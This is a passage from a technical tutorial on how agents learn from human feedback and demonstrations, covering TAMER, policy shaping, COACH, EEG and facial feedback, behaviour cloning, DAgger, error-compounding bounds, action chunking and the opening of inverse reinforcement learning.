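Deep TAMER tested its agent on the Atari game Bowling, in which reinforcement learning agents had scored 35 to 70 points out of 270 even after days of training. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up outscoring their trainers. The original TAMER, which used a linear model, learned nothing useful from the same images.

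The trainers had played only two recorded games themselves, so beating them is a modest achievement, but it supports the idea that people can judge play that is better than their own. The experiment also showed that the assumed feedback delay matters. Trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen to give feedback, 2 to 4 seconds after the decisive action. A distribution that allowed for delays of up to 4 seconds worked better than the shorter one Knox and Stone had suggested.

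### Approval as evidence about the right action

TAMER tries to predict the size of the trainer's feedback. *Policy shaping*, which Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013, uses only whether the feedback is positive or negative. According to Li and colleagues, it treats feedback as a label for whether an action is optimal and uses that label directly as advice about the policy.

Suppose that the trainer correctly labels an action as right or wrong with probability $C$, independently each time. If the action is right, each approval is $C/(1-C)$ times as likely as it would be if the action were wrong, and each disapproval changes the odds by the same factor in the other direction. Approvals and disapprovals therefore cancel in pairs, and only the difference between their numbers matters. If this difference is $\Delta$ and the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability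 that it is right becomes

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

If an owner's feedback is 80% reliable and she has approved of route B three more times than she has disapproved, the probability that B is right is $0.8^3/(0.8^3 + 0.2^3) = 0.512/0.520 \approx 0.985$. If her feedback were only 60% reliable, the same three net approvals would give 0.77. At 50%, the probability would stay at 0.5 however often she pressed the button.

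The agent can combine this probability with what it has learned from a task reward by multiplying the two policies and rescaling the result. Suppose the step penalty alone leads the robot to choose A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If exactly one of the two routes is right, the owner's feedback gives B a probability of 0.985 and A a probability of 0.015. The products are about 0.098 for B and 0.014 for A, so the robot will choose B with probability 0.88. The robot's own experience can still outweigh the feedback if it favors A strongly enough. If the robot had preferred A with probability 0.999, three net approvals would have raised the probability of B to only about 0.06.

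The weak point is the assumption of independence. If the owner consistently misjudges the length of route B, her tenth approval gives the robot no information beyond the first, but the formula still raises the probability closer to 1.

### Approval as a comparison with the agent's habits

TAMER and policy shaping also both assume that how well the agent usually behaves does not affect the feedback for a given action. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, the participants gave feedback on a slider that ran from −50 for punishment to 50 for praise.

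The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and programmed it to behave that way for two episodes. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode every dog took the alright route, so all participants judged the same first step and only the dog's history differed.

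| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. The difference between the bad dogs and the other two groups was statistically significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the advantage is a good model of human feedback. With $w = 4$, the delivery robot's routes A and B have returns of −7 and −5. If the robot takes each route half the time, its average return is −6, so the advantage is +1 for B and −1 for A. Once the robot always takes B, the average is −5 and B's advantage is 0, so the owner's praise fades as the robot learns the route.

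The experiment only partly fits this model. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but participants gave the "alright" dogs clearly negative feedback for taking their usual route. They may have been comparing the dog with the progress they expected. The study shows that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but it doesn't show that feedback equals the advantage.

### COACH and the problem of fading praise

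The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this model is COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In a standard *actor-critic* algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second component that estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected. COACH puts the trainer in the place of the critic. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, feedback $f$ changes the parameters by

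$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\,f$$

Moving the parameters $\theta$ along the gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a \mid s)$ makes the action more likely, so positive feedback leads the agent to take the action more often and negative feedback leads it to take the action less often. Dividing by $\pi(a \mid s)$ compensates for the agent having fewer chances to learn about actions it rarely tries.

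Suppose the robot chooses B with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and A otherwise. At $\theta = 0$ both have probability 0.5. From there, $\theta$ rises by $0.5\alpha$ if the robot takes B and the owner gives it +1, or if it takes A and she gives it −1. With $\alpha = 1$, either trip raises the probability of B to 0.62. When this probability reaches 0.95, the advantage of B has fallen to 0.1 and further praise has almost no effect.

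TAMER can go wrong with the same owner. Suppose the robot often failed to cross the room at first, so she gave it +1 whenever it succeeded by route A. Later it tries route B and she gives it +2. A TAMER agent now predicts 2 for B and 1 for A, so it takes B. As she gets used to this, she gives B only an occasional 0.5, and each 0.5 lowers TAMER's prediction for B. When that prediction drops below 1, the robot goes back to route A, over the rug, although she has never criticised route B. COACH avoids this because any positive feedback makes B more likely. Complete silence would have been harmless for TAMER too, since it skips the update when there is no feedback, but an algorithm that records silence as feedback of 0 would unlearn B even faster.

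MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot with a camera. They used TAMER and many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it started to move forward. Because the single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, it had lowered the predicted reward for staying still.

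They also trained the TurtleBot in five behaviours, such as following the ball or going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so COACH needed its own way to deal with the trainer's late reactions. It applied feedback to the action from 6 steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds, and with decreasing strength to the actions before that. For ordinary feedback, the strength halved about every half second. The trainer could also approve of a whole sequence of actions with a special reward of +4, whose strength took almost 4 minutes to halve.

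With COACH, the robot learned each behaviour in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned three but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. For one of those two, the trainer used a technique from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow the ball, then leading it to the cylinder with the ball and finally rewarding the whole approach. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and used strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, so the results show what COACH can do with an expert trainer but not how it compares with TAMER when ordinary users do the training.

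### When the trainer has a different scheme in mind

An agent can't know in advance what its trainer means by "good". *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) therefore examines how several algorithms perform with three kinds of perfectly consistent trainer. One gives the immediate reward of each step as feedback, another gives 1 for the action she would have chosen and 0 for any other, and the third gives the advantage.

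COACH gives early and late steps of an episode equal weight, so it behaves as if there were no discounting. Suppose the agent can go right for a reward of 10, or left for 4 followed by 10 one step later. Going left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, which is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6, but under COACH the agent learns to go left for any $\gamma$. A variant called E-COACH corrects this by multiplying each update by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the episode began. Unlike COACH, it also doesn't weaken the effect of feedback on older actions.

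| Algorithm | Immediate reward | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Fails, because it ignores later rewards | Works if it explores enough | No proof, had difficulty in a test |
| Q-learning | Converges to the best policy | Converges to the best policy | No proof, did well in a test |
| COACH | Can settle on a worse policy | Can settle on a worse policy | Should converge |
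| E-COACH | Converges | Converges | Converges |

For E-COACH, "converges" means that the policy stops improving, which can happen at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The tests used a 10 × 10 grid.

The delivery robot example shows why TAMER fails with immediate rewards. Every step that avoids the rug carries a penalty of 1, whether it leads towards the destination or away from it, so immediate rewards alone cannot guide the robot there. Shah and colleagues add that, according to behavioural research, few human trainers give immediate rewards.

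The guarantee for a trainer who gives 1 or 0 also has a gap, because its proof compares endless sequences of feedback. In these, an agent that always acts correctly receives $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, and each mistake removes one of the terms. But the delivery task ends after five correct steps along route B, which yield about 4.9 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A robot that alternates forever between a correct step and a step back receives about 50. Q-learning and E-COACH both maximise this discounted sum, so for them the loop is the better policy. If the trainer gives −1 instead of 0 for wrong actions, the loop yields only about 0.5, and completing the delivery becomes the better policy.

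### Adding a task reward

Trainers are usually good at getting an agent started, but they make mistakes and get bored. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe human feedback as rich but flawed and the task reward as poor but flawless. They took two finished TAMER models $\hat{H}$ from Mountain Car, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of the nineteen trainers, and tested eight ways to use such a model in a Sarsa(λ) agent that learned from the task reward over 500 episodes.

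The most effective method left the agent's learning alone and influenced only its choice of action:

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + k\,\hat{H}(s,a)\right]$$

The weight $k$ shrank by 2% after every episode, leaving about 13% after 100 episodes. With the typical trainer's model, this agent earned more reward over the 500 episodes than either TAMER or Sarsa(λ) alone, and it also performed better at the end. The next best method used the TAMER model alone to choose the action, with a probability that shrank in the same way. Adding $\hat{H}$ to the reward with a shrinking weight also worked. Methods that changed the agent's model at the start, for example by treating $\hat{H}$ as an extra input, tended to do badly.

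One of the eight methods turned $\hat{H}$ into a potential by setting each state's potential to the highest feedback predicted in that state. It had the least effect of the eight. Knox and Stone suggest that human feedback may indicate which action is better in a given state, but little about which states are better. This would be expected if feedback resembles an advantage, since subtracting the state's value removes the information about how states compare. Another possible explanation they note is that the trainers had adapted to TAMER, which does not use comparisons between states.

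Human guidance also changed which starting values worked best. Sarsa(λ) alone did best when its values started too high, but nearly all the combined methods did better with low ones. Values that start too high can only fall, so if the trainer's model steers the agent towards a good action, that action's value falls first and the untried alternatives start to look better.

In these experiments the trainer finished before the agent started to learn from the task reward. In 2012 Knox and Stone went on to study agents that learn from the trainer and the task reward at the same time. A weight that shrinks on a fixed schedule is less suitable there, because the trainer may step in at any time.

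### Reading faces

Trainers give a lot of feedback at first and then very little. Fatigue is probably not the only explanation. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent deliberately performed worse whenever feedback became rare, and the trainers responded with more feedback. This fits the idea that people stop commenting on behaviour they have come to expect. Whatever the cause, an agent that still needs feedback could look for signals that require no effort from the trainer.

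Li and colleagues studied the facial expressions of 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. The visitors used TAMER to train an agent to play Infinite Mario, a platform game, while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers told some of them that their expressions would help to train the agent, but only key presses did, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a museum. Afterwards, the researchers trained a neural network to predict from the recordings whether a visitor had pressed the key for approval or disapproval.

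The predictions were more accurate for visitors who believed their expressions counted, because these visitors tended to exaggerate them. Competition between trainers also made their faces more expressive. In a simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone.

But an exaggerated smile is no longer involuntary, and keeping it up for an hour may be as tiring as pressing keys. Another problem is that the network learned from moments when people pressed a key, while a real agent would also have to judge faces at all other times, when a smile may have nothing to do with the game.

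### Reading brain signals

*Electroencephalography* (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a person notices an error, even a machine's, the signal shows a characteristic negative deflection, the *error-related potential*. The response is automatic, so an observer can't easily exaggerate it or forget to give it. It also requires no movement, which makes it attractive for people with disabilities.

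The agent needs a *decoder*, a classifier that estimates from a short stretch of EEG whether the person has just perceived an error. Calibrating the decoder requires labeled recordings, so the researcher must already know which of the agent's actions were wrong. If the recordings come from the task the agent is supposed to learn, the researcher needs to know the solution before training starts.

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to avoid this circularity by calibrating the decoder on one game and using it on another, and it worked on new games without retraining. Five people watched an agent play three simple grid games, in which it moved a cursor to a target, caught a falling egg or found its way through a maze. They gave their feedback before the agent's training began, while watching pre-generated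 sequences of play. From the decoded labels, the researchers estimated action values with a noisy-choice model that allows for mistakes, and turned these into an extra reward. They report that this feedback made training 2.25 times as fast, and that their method needed about 76% fewer labels than asking about every step. With five participants and small grids, the study shows that the idea is feasible, but not how well it works for people in general.

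A decoder with moderate accuracy can be useful if the agent visits the same situations often. Suppose the decoder is right 80% of the time, for both errors and correct actions, and the agent receives 1 for "no error" and 0 for "error". A correct action then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, a gap of 0.6 compared with 1 for perfect labels. At 55% accuracy the gap shrinks to 0.1, and the agent needs far more repetitions to tell the actions apart.

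Alarms become less reliable as the agent improves. If it makes 10 errors in 100 actions, the same 80% decoder will detect 8 errors but also raise 18 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its alarms will be real. An agent that corrects itself after every alarm would mostly abandon good actions.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used error-related potentials to train a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a can and put it down at a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a bottle and two other obstacles. A decoder split the EEG into 2-second windows and estimated the probability $p$ of a perceived error. The arm's reward combined $1 - p$ with a sparse reward for success and a penalty for collisions.

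The EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people. Kim and colleagues tested the decoder on each person after training it on the others, so it needed no calibration for a new user. Its accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most people but barely above chance for some. The table shows the results for the last third of training.

| Reward | Success rate | Deviation from the ideal path |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse task reward only | 0% | 0.52 |
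| Sparse reward and decoded EEG | 39% | 0.45 |
| Sparse reward and hand-written guidance | 54% | 0.43 |

Kim and colleagues call the EEG results comparable to those with hand-written guidance. That is generous for a difference of 15 percentage points, although results varied so much between runs that the true gap is uncertain. The arm also learned better when the EEG's weight in the reward was raised above the default. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), reports the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

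The larger problem is that nobody watched the simulated arm. The 12 people had watched a different robot years earlier, and the software replayed their EEG recordings during training. The recordings can't reflect anyone's opinion of how close the arm came to the lemon, so any link between the signals and the arm's behaviour had to come from the software. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from error signals as noisy as real EEG. Someone would need to repeat it with live observers to find out whether people's brain signals reveal which paths they prefer.

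## Behaviour cloning: copying demonstrated actions

A person who demonstrates a task shows the agent what to do from the start, whereas a trainer who gives feedback can only react to what the agent has already tried. The simplest way to use a demonstration is *behaviour cloning*, which turns each step into a training example, with the state as the input and the person's action as the correct answer. A model learns to predict these actions by ordinary supervised learning, and its predictions become the policy. The agent needs no reward and doesn't have to explore.

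### The objective

With $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, the usual objective is to minimise the *log loss*:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gave the person's action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave that action a probability of 0.01. The procedure has three steps:

1. A person performs the task while software records every state and action.
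2. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the loss on these recordings.
3. The agent acts on its own and uses $\hat\pi$ to choose an action in each state it reaches.

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot steers it along route B eight times and along route A twice. If $p$ is the probability that the policy sets off along B, the loss at the starting square is $-8\log p - 2\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.8$. The trained policy copies the owner's habits, including how often she takes each route.

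When the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, programmers often minimise the squared distance between the predicted and the demonstrated action instead. This can go wrong if people solve the task in different ways. If half the drivers pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the average of their steering angles leads straight into it.

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on human-written answers is also behaviour cloning. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the log loss above also underlies language modelling in general. Developers often follow this fine-tuning with training on people's preferences.

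### ALVINN, a van that learned to steer

ALVINN ("Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network"), a famous early case, steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The 1988 version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN*, learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images. The software also supplied the correct steering direction for each image, so the network was not yet copying a driver. After training, it drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

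Three years later, Pomerleau (1991) trained the network on human driving instead, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and its 30 output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the network learned to predict the driver's steering from the current image. After about five minutes, it could drive the van by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, even on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

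A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so copying the recordings alone would not have taught the network how to get back there when it sometimes drifted. Pomerleau therefore shifted every camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres off course. He changed the steering direction for each shifted image to steer the van back on course.

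He also had to prevent a long straight stretch from teaching the network always to drive straight ahead. The software kept a store of 200 examples, and each new batch replaced 15 of them. The software removed the ten that the network already predicted best and five others at random, so that examples of the driver briefly steering the wrong way would not accumulate.

The shifted images solved the drifting problem because a programmer could calculate what the driver would have done from a different position on the road, but in most tasks nobody has a formula for this.

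### How small mistakes compound

Supervised learning normally assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. A cloned policy violates this assumption because its actions determine which states it reaches. If the owner always steers the delivery robot round the rug, the recordings never show the robot on it. A robot that strays onto the rug has no demonstrated action to copy there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which may take it further from anything the owner demonstrated.

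Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose that each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps. If $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy and the clone $\hat\pi$ picks a different action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the demonstrator visits, then

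$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. This is the highest cost possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the same error rate would produce about one mistake per run.

The worst case can actually occur. The error rate is an average over all 100 steps, so a clone that always goes wrong at the first step and copies perfectly at the other 99 has an error rate of exactly 0.01. If the task offers no way back, all 100 steps of every run are wrong. A clone with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step does somewhat better, because it usually gets part of the way first. Its expected number of wrong steps is

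$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

The quadratic growth is easier to see at lower error rates. With a 0.01% chance of going wrong at each step, the expected number of wrong steps is about 0.5 in a task of 100 steps and about 2 in a task of 200.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the agent's own mistakes

More demonstrations of the same kind don't necessarily help, because they cover the same states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed to collect the missing examples in the states that the agent itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (for "Dataset Aggregation", published in 2011), works as follows:

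1. The expert performs the task, and the agent trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The agent runs its current policy and records the states it visits.
3. The expert states, for each of these states, which action they would have taken.
4. The agent adds the states and the expert's answers to all the earlier data.
5. It trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the programmer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test. In a variant, the expert controls some steps in the early rounds so a bad first policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states.

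The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning. In each round the agent uses the policy that best fits all the data so far, and under suitable conditions on the loss, its average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Since the error in each round refers to the states that the current policy visited, a low average means that at least one of the policies does well on its own states. For that policy,

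$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the states collected over all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With an error rate of 0.01, 100 steps and $u = 1$, the main term is 1 instead of 100. If recovering from a mistake can cost 5, it is 5. But if a single mistake is fatal, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's bound is no better than the one for plain cloning.

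Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering for the game images. Plain cloning did not improve with more data because good laps are much alike. The policy trained with SMILe, an earlier interactive method by Ross and Bagnell, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

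In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the game exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the plain behaviour clone never learned what to do right in front of one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states, and the next policies learned to jump. The best version of DAgger travelled about 3,030 units per stage on average, where stages were roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

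DAgger's advantage was small in a third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter. Plain cloning recognised 83.6% of the letters and DAgger 85.5%. In this task, a mistake changes only one input to the next prediction, the previous letter, and doesn't affect the image of the next letter.

With DAgger, the expert has to label states without being in control. It is hard to say how far to turn the wheel while the policy is driving, because people steer by watching how the kart responds. The expert also has to label many states, about 1,000 per round in the kart game and 5,000 in Mario, which is easy for a planning program but tedious for a person. On a physical robot, the early policies make their mistakes in the real world. Human-gated versions of DAgger avoid some of these problems by letting the person take over when they think it necessary.

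### When cloning does not depend on the length of the task

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain cloning, yet people kept using it successfully. Foster and colleagues re-examined the argument and found that with the log loss, the length of the task need not matter at all. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, the return of a trajectory lies between 0 and $G_{\max}$, and the agent chooses from a set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the demonstrator's. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone's expected return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

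$$8\,G_{\max}\,\frac{\log\left(2|\Pi|/\delta\right)}{n}$$

The number of steps does not appear in this formula. With a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations, a reward of 1 for success and $\delta = 0.05$, the clone's success rate is at most 0.14 below the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof counts trajectories instead of steps. The log losses along a demonstration add up to $-\log$ of the probability that the policy would make that whole sequence of choices, so minimising them fits entire trajectories. Until the clone first deviates from the demonstrator, both are in the same states. The chance that a run contains a deviation is therefore the same whichever is in control, and one can measure it on the demonstrator's states. A deviation lowers the run's return by at most $G_{\max}$, however many mistakes follow.

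This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, because an error rate per step doesn't determine how mistakes are distributed across runs. An error rate of 0.01 could mean that every run of 100 steps contains one mistake, or that one run in 100 consists entirely of mistakes and the others are perfect. If mistakes are irreversible and each wrong step adds a cost of 1, the expected cost can reach 100 in the first case but is only 1 in the second. The quadratic bound must hold in both cases. Foster and colleagues bound the share of runs that contain any mistake, which rules out the first case once there are enough demonstrations.

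Their result depends on several assumptions:

- **Total reward.** If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, $G_{\max}$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with the length of the task. This is still better than quadratic growth.
- **Shared parameters.** The policy has to use the same parameters throughout the task, as most neural networks do. If it has separate parameters for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, and the quadratic growth returns when there are rewards at every step. DAgger can still help in this case.
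- **A consistent demonstrator.** If the demonstrator sometimes acts at random, the shortfall may shrink only with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.
- **A demonstrator the model can represent.** The main theorem requires $\Pi$ to contain the demonstrator's policy, although the paper also has weaker results for cases where it doesn't.

The paper also proves that, under the conditions of the main theorem, no interactive algorithm, including DAgger, can improve on the linear growth for every set of policies, even if mistakes are easy to correct. The Mario experiment probably fell outside these conditions. The expert knew the game's internal state and could look ahead, while the clone was a simple linear model that received only features of the recent images. No amount of data would have let it copy the expert exactly.

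Foster and colleagues cloned agents trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the length of the tasks and rescaled the rewards to make the results comparable. The clones' shortfall did not grow with length, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. In text generation, the clone's performance was also largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut.

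### Why continuous actions are harder

A language model can pick exactly the same token as a human writer, but a robot almost never reproduces a human's steering angle exactly. Almost every run therefore deviates at the first step, so a bound on the share of runs with no deviation is useless. The robot's performance depends on whether these tiny deviations shrink or grow.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that they can grow exponentially even in tasks that look harmless. In their examples the demonstrator is consistent and reacts smoothly to changes in the state. The system is also *stable*, both on its own and under the demonstrator's control, which means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. A learner can make its error on the demonstrator's states small, at some level $\epsilon_n$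 that falls with the number of demonstrations $n$. But for any algorithm that produces smooth policies with at most a fixed amount of random noise, there is a task in which the error during execution is at least proportional to

$$\min\left\{1.05^T\,\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how sharply the policy can react to changes in the state. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 11 after 50 steps and about 131 after 100.

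The proof relies on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. As a simplified example, let $x$ be a robot's signed distance from the centre of a corridor, and suppose that $x$ halves at every step if the robot does nothing. A steering action $a$ changes $x$ to $0.5x + a$ on one robot and to $0.5x - a$ on another with reversed steering. If an expert corrects the first robot with $a = -0.6x$, each step changes $x$ to $-0.1x$. The same correction on the second robot gives $0.5x + 0.6x = 1.1x$, so a deviation of 1 millimetre grows to almost 12 centimetres in 50 steps.

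If the expert never leaves the centre line, the recordings contain only $x = 0$ and $a = 0$. They don't show which robot the agent has or how to correct it. In this example the agent could take the safe option of never steering, but in the construction by Simchowitz and colleagues, doing nothing would fail to match the demonstrations.

This result holds however the agent processes the demonstrations, provided that it cannot practise and its policy is of this simple kind. If the system isn't stable on its own, exponential growth is unavoidable for some tasks whatever policy the agent uses. The argument doesn't apply to adversarial imitation, because there the agent practises in the environment until its behaviour resembles the demonstrator's. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states and the expert keeps the system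 stable.

### Several actions at once, or noisier demonstrations

Robot engineers had found practical remedies before this theory appeared. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions from a single state and carries them all out before it reads the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth of errors if the system is stable on its own.

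Chunking helps because the agent responds less often to deviations that its own faulty correction has made worse, as the corridor robot shows. Suppose the agent controls the robot with reversed steering but has learned the correction for the other one. If it observes the deviation before every action, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, from $x$ to $1.46x$ after four steps. If it instead plans four actions in advance, it expects the first to remove most of the deviation, so it plans $-0.6x$, $0.06x$, $-0.006x$ and $0.0006x$. The first action still increases the deviation to $1.1x$, but the later actions are so small that the robot's natural tendency to return to the centre then reduces it to $0.49x$, $0.25x$ and $0.12x$.

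This is compatible with the exponential lower bound because the bound applies to policies that choose every action from the current state alone, and a policy in the middle of a chunk doesn't do that. The stability condition is also realistic for many robot arms, because the policy often only sets the gripper's target position, and a fast low-level controller moves it there and corrects disturbances on the way. Chunking slows the robot's reactions, since a robot halfway through a chunk won't respond to a cup that has just tipped over.

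Systems that aren't stable on their own need different demonstrations, because changing the policy is not enough. Zhang and colleagues analyse a remedy that adds random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The noise pushes the corridor robot off the centre line, so the recordings show how the expert steers back. This has the same purpose as Pomerleau's shifted images, but it requires an expert who can recover from disturbances instead of a programmer who can calculate the right correction. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't need repeated rounds of questions about the agent's mistakes.

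Zhang and colleagues tested noisy demonstrations on two simulated bodies common in robotics research. On HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, enough noise significantly improved the clone, bringing it level with interactive methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than simple noise because its poor early policies collected unhelpful data. Simchowitz and colleagues tested chunking on a deliberately difficult system. Ordinary cloning with a squared error drifted badly. A *diffusion policy*, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and executing chunks of 4 or 8 actions improved it further. Over long runs, however, the robot stayed closer to the expert's path when it did nothing than when it followed any of the learned policies.

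According to Zhang and colleagues, the recent successes of robots trained by behaviour cloning have coincided with the use of action chunks, carefully selected demonstrations and generative models such as diffusion policies. Their theory explains why action chunks and the choice of demonstrations matter even when the expert is perfectly consistent. It is less informative about performance in a cluttered kitchen, because it assumes that the policy receives the exact state of the system instead of a camera image.

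### The demonstrator as the limit

All these results compare the clone with the person it copies. Foster and colleagues' bound is just as valid for a bad demonstrator as for a good one. If the owner always takes route C, a perfect clone will too.

A clone can remove random mistakes. The Boltzmann-rational owner with $\beta = 1$ chose route B only 79% of the time, but a clone that always takes her most frequent action will choose it every time. This works only because most of her choices were right. If she had usually chosen C by mistake, the same rule would make the robot wrong more consistently, and it could not detect the error from the recordings. To correct a consistent mistake like this, the agent needs another signal, such as a task reward or a person's judgement of which trajectories are better.

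The clone also doesn't learn why the owner avoids the rug. If a trolley blocks route B, the clone has no recording to copy, but an agent that had estimated how much she minds wheel marks could calculate whether to take A or C.

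## Inverse reinforcement learning by matching where people go

When a trolley blocks route B, what the delivery robot should do depends on how much its owner minds wheel marks. Her demonstrations give evidence of this, because each trip along route B took two more steps than crossing the rug would have. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses such evidence to infer a reward function that explains a person's behaviour. The agent then maximises the inferred reward by ordinary reinforcement learning or planning.

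### The problem and its trivial solution

Ng and Russell formulated the problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The learner knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and a policy it assumes is optimal. It must find a reward function that makes this policy optimal.

Suppose the rewards depend only on the state, and relabel the actions so that the demonstrated policy always takes action $a_1$. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the condition that the list of rewards $R$ must satisfy for every other action $a$:

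$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, and $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ lists the values of all states under the demonstrated policy. The condition therefore requires the next state to be at least as valuable, on average, after $a_1$ as after any other action.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition because it makes every policy optimal, but it can't be used to predict behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among the valid rewards. Their method favours rewards that make the demonstrated action better than the next best one by as wide a margin as possible, and it penalises large rewards so that most states end up with a reward of zero. Linear programming, a standard technique, solves the resulting problem efficiently.

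If the owner always takes route B, her behaviour is optimal for any $w$ of at least 2. Route B beats A by $w - 2$ and C by 2, so its margin over the next best route stops growing at $w = 4$, and a small penalty on $w$ selects 4. This matches her true value only by luck. If route C had taken 9 steps, the same rule would have selected 6, even though she would mind the rug no more.

### Matching features instead of finding the reward

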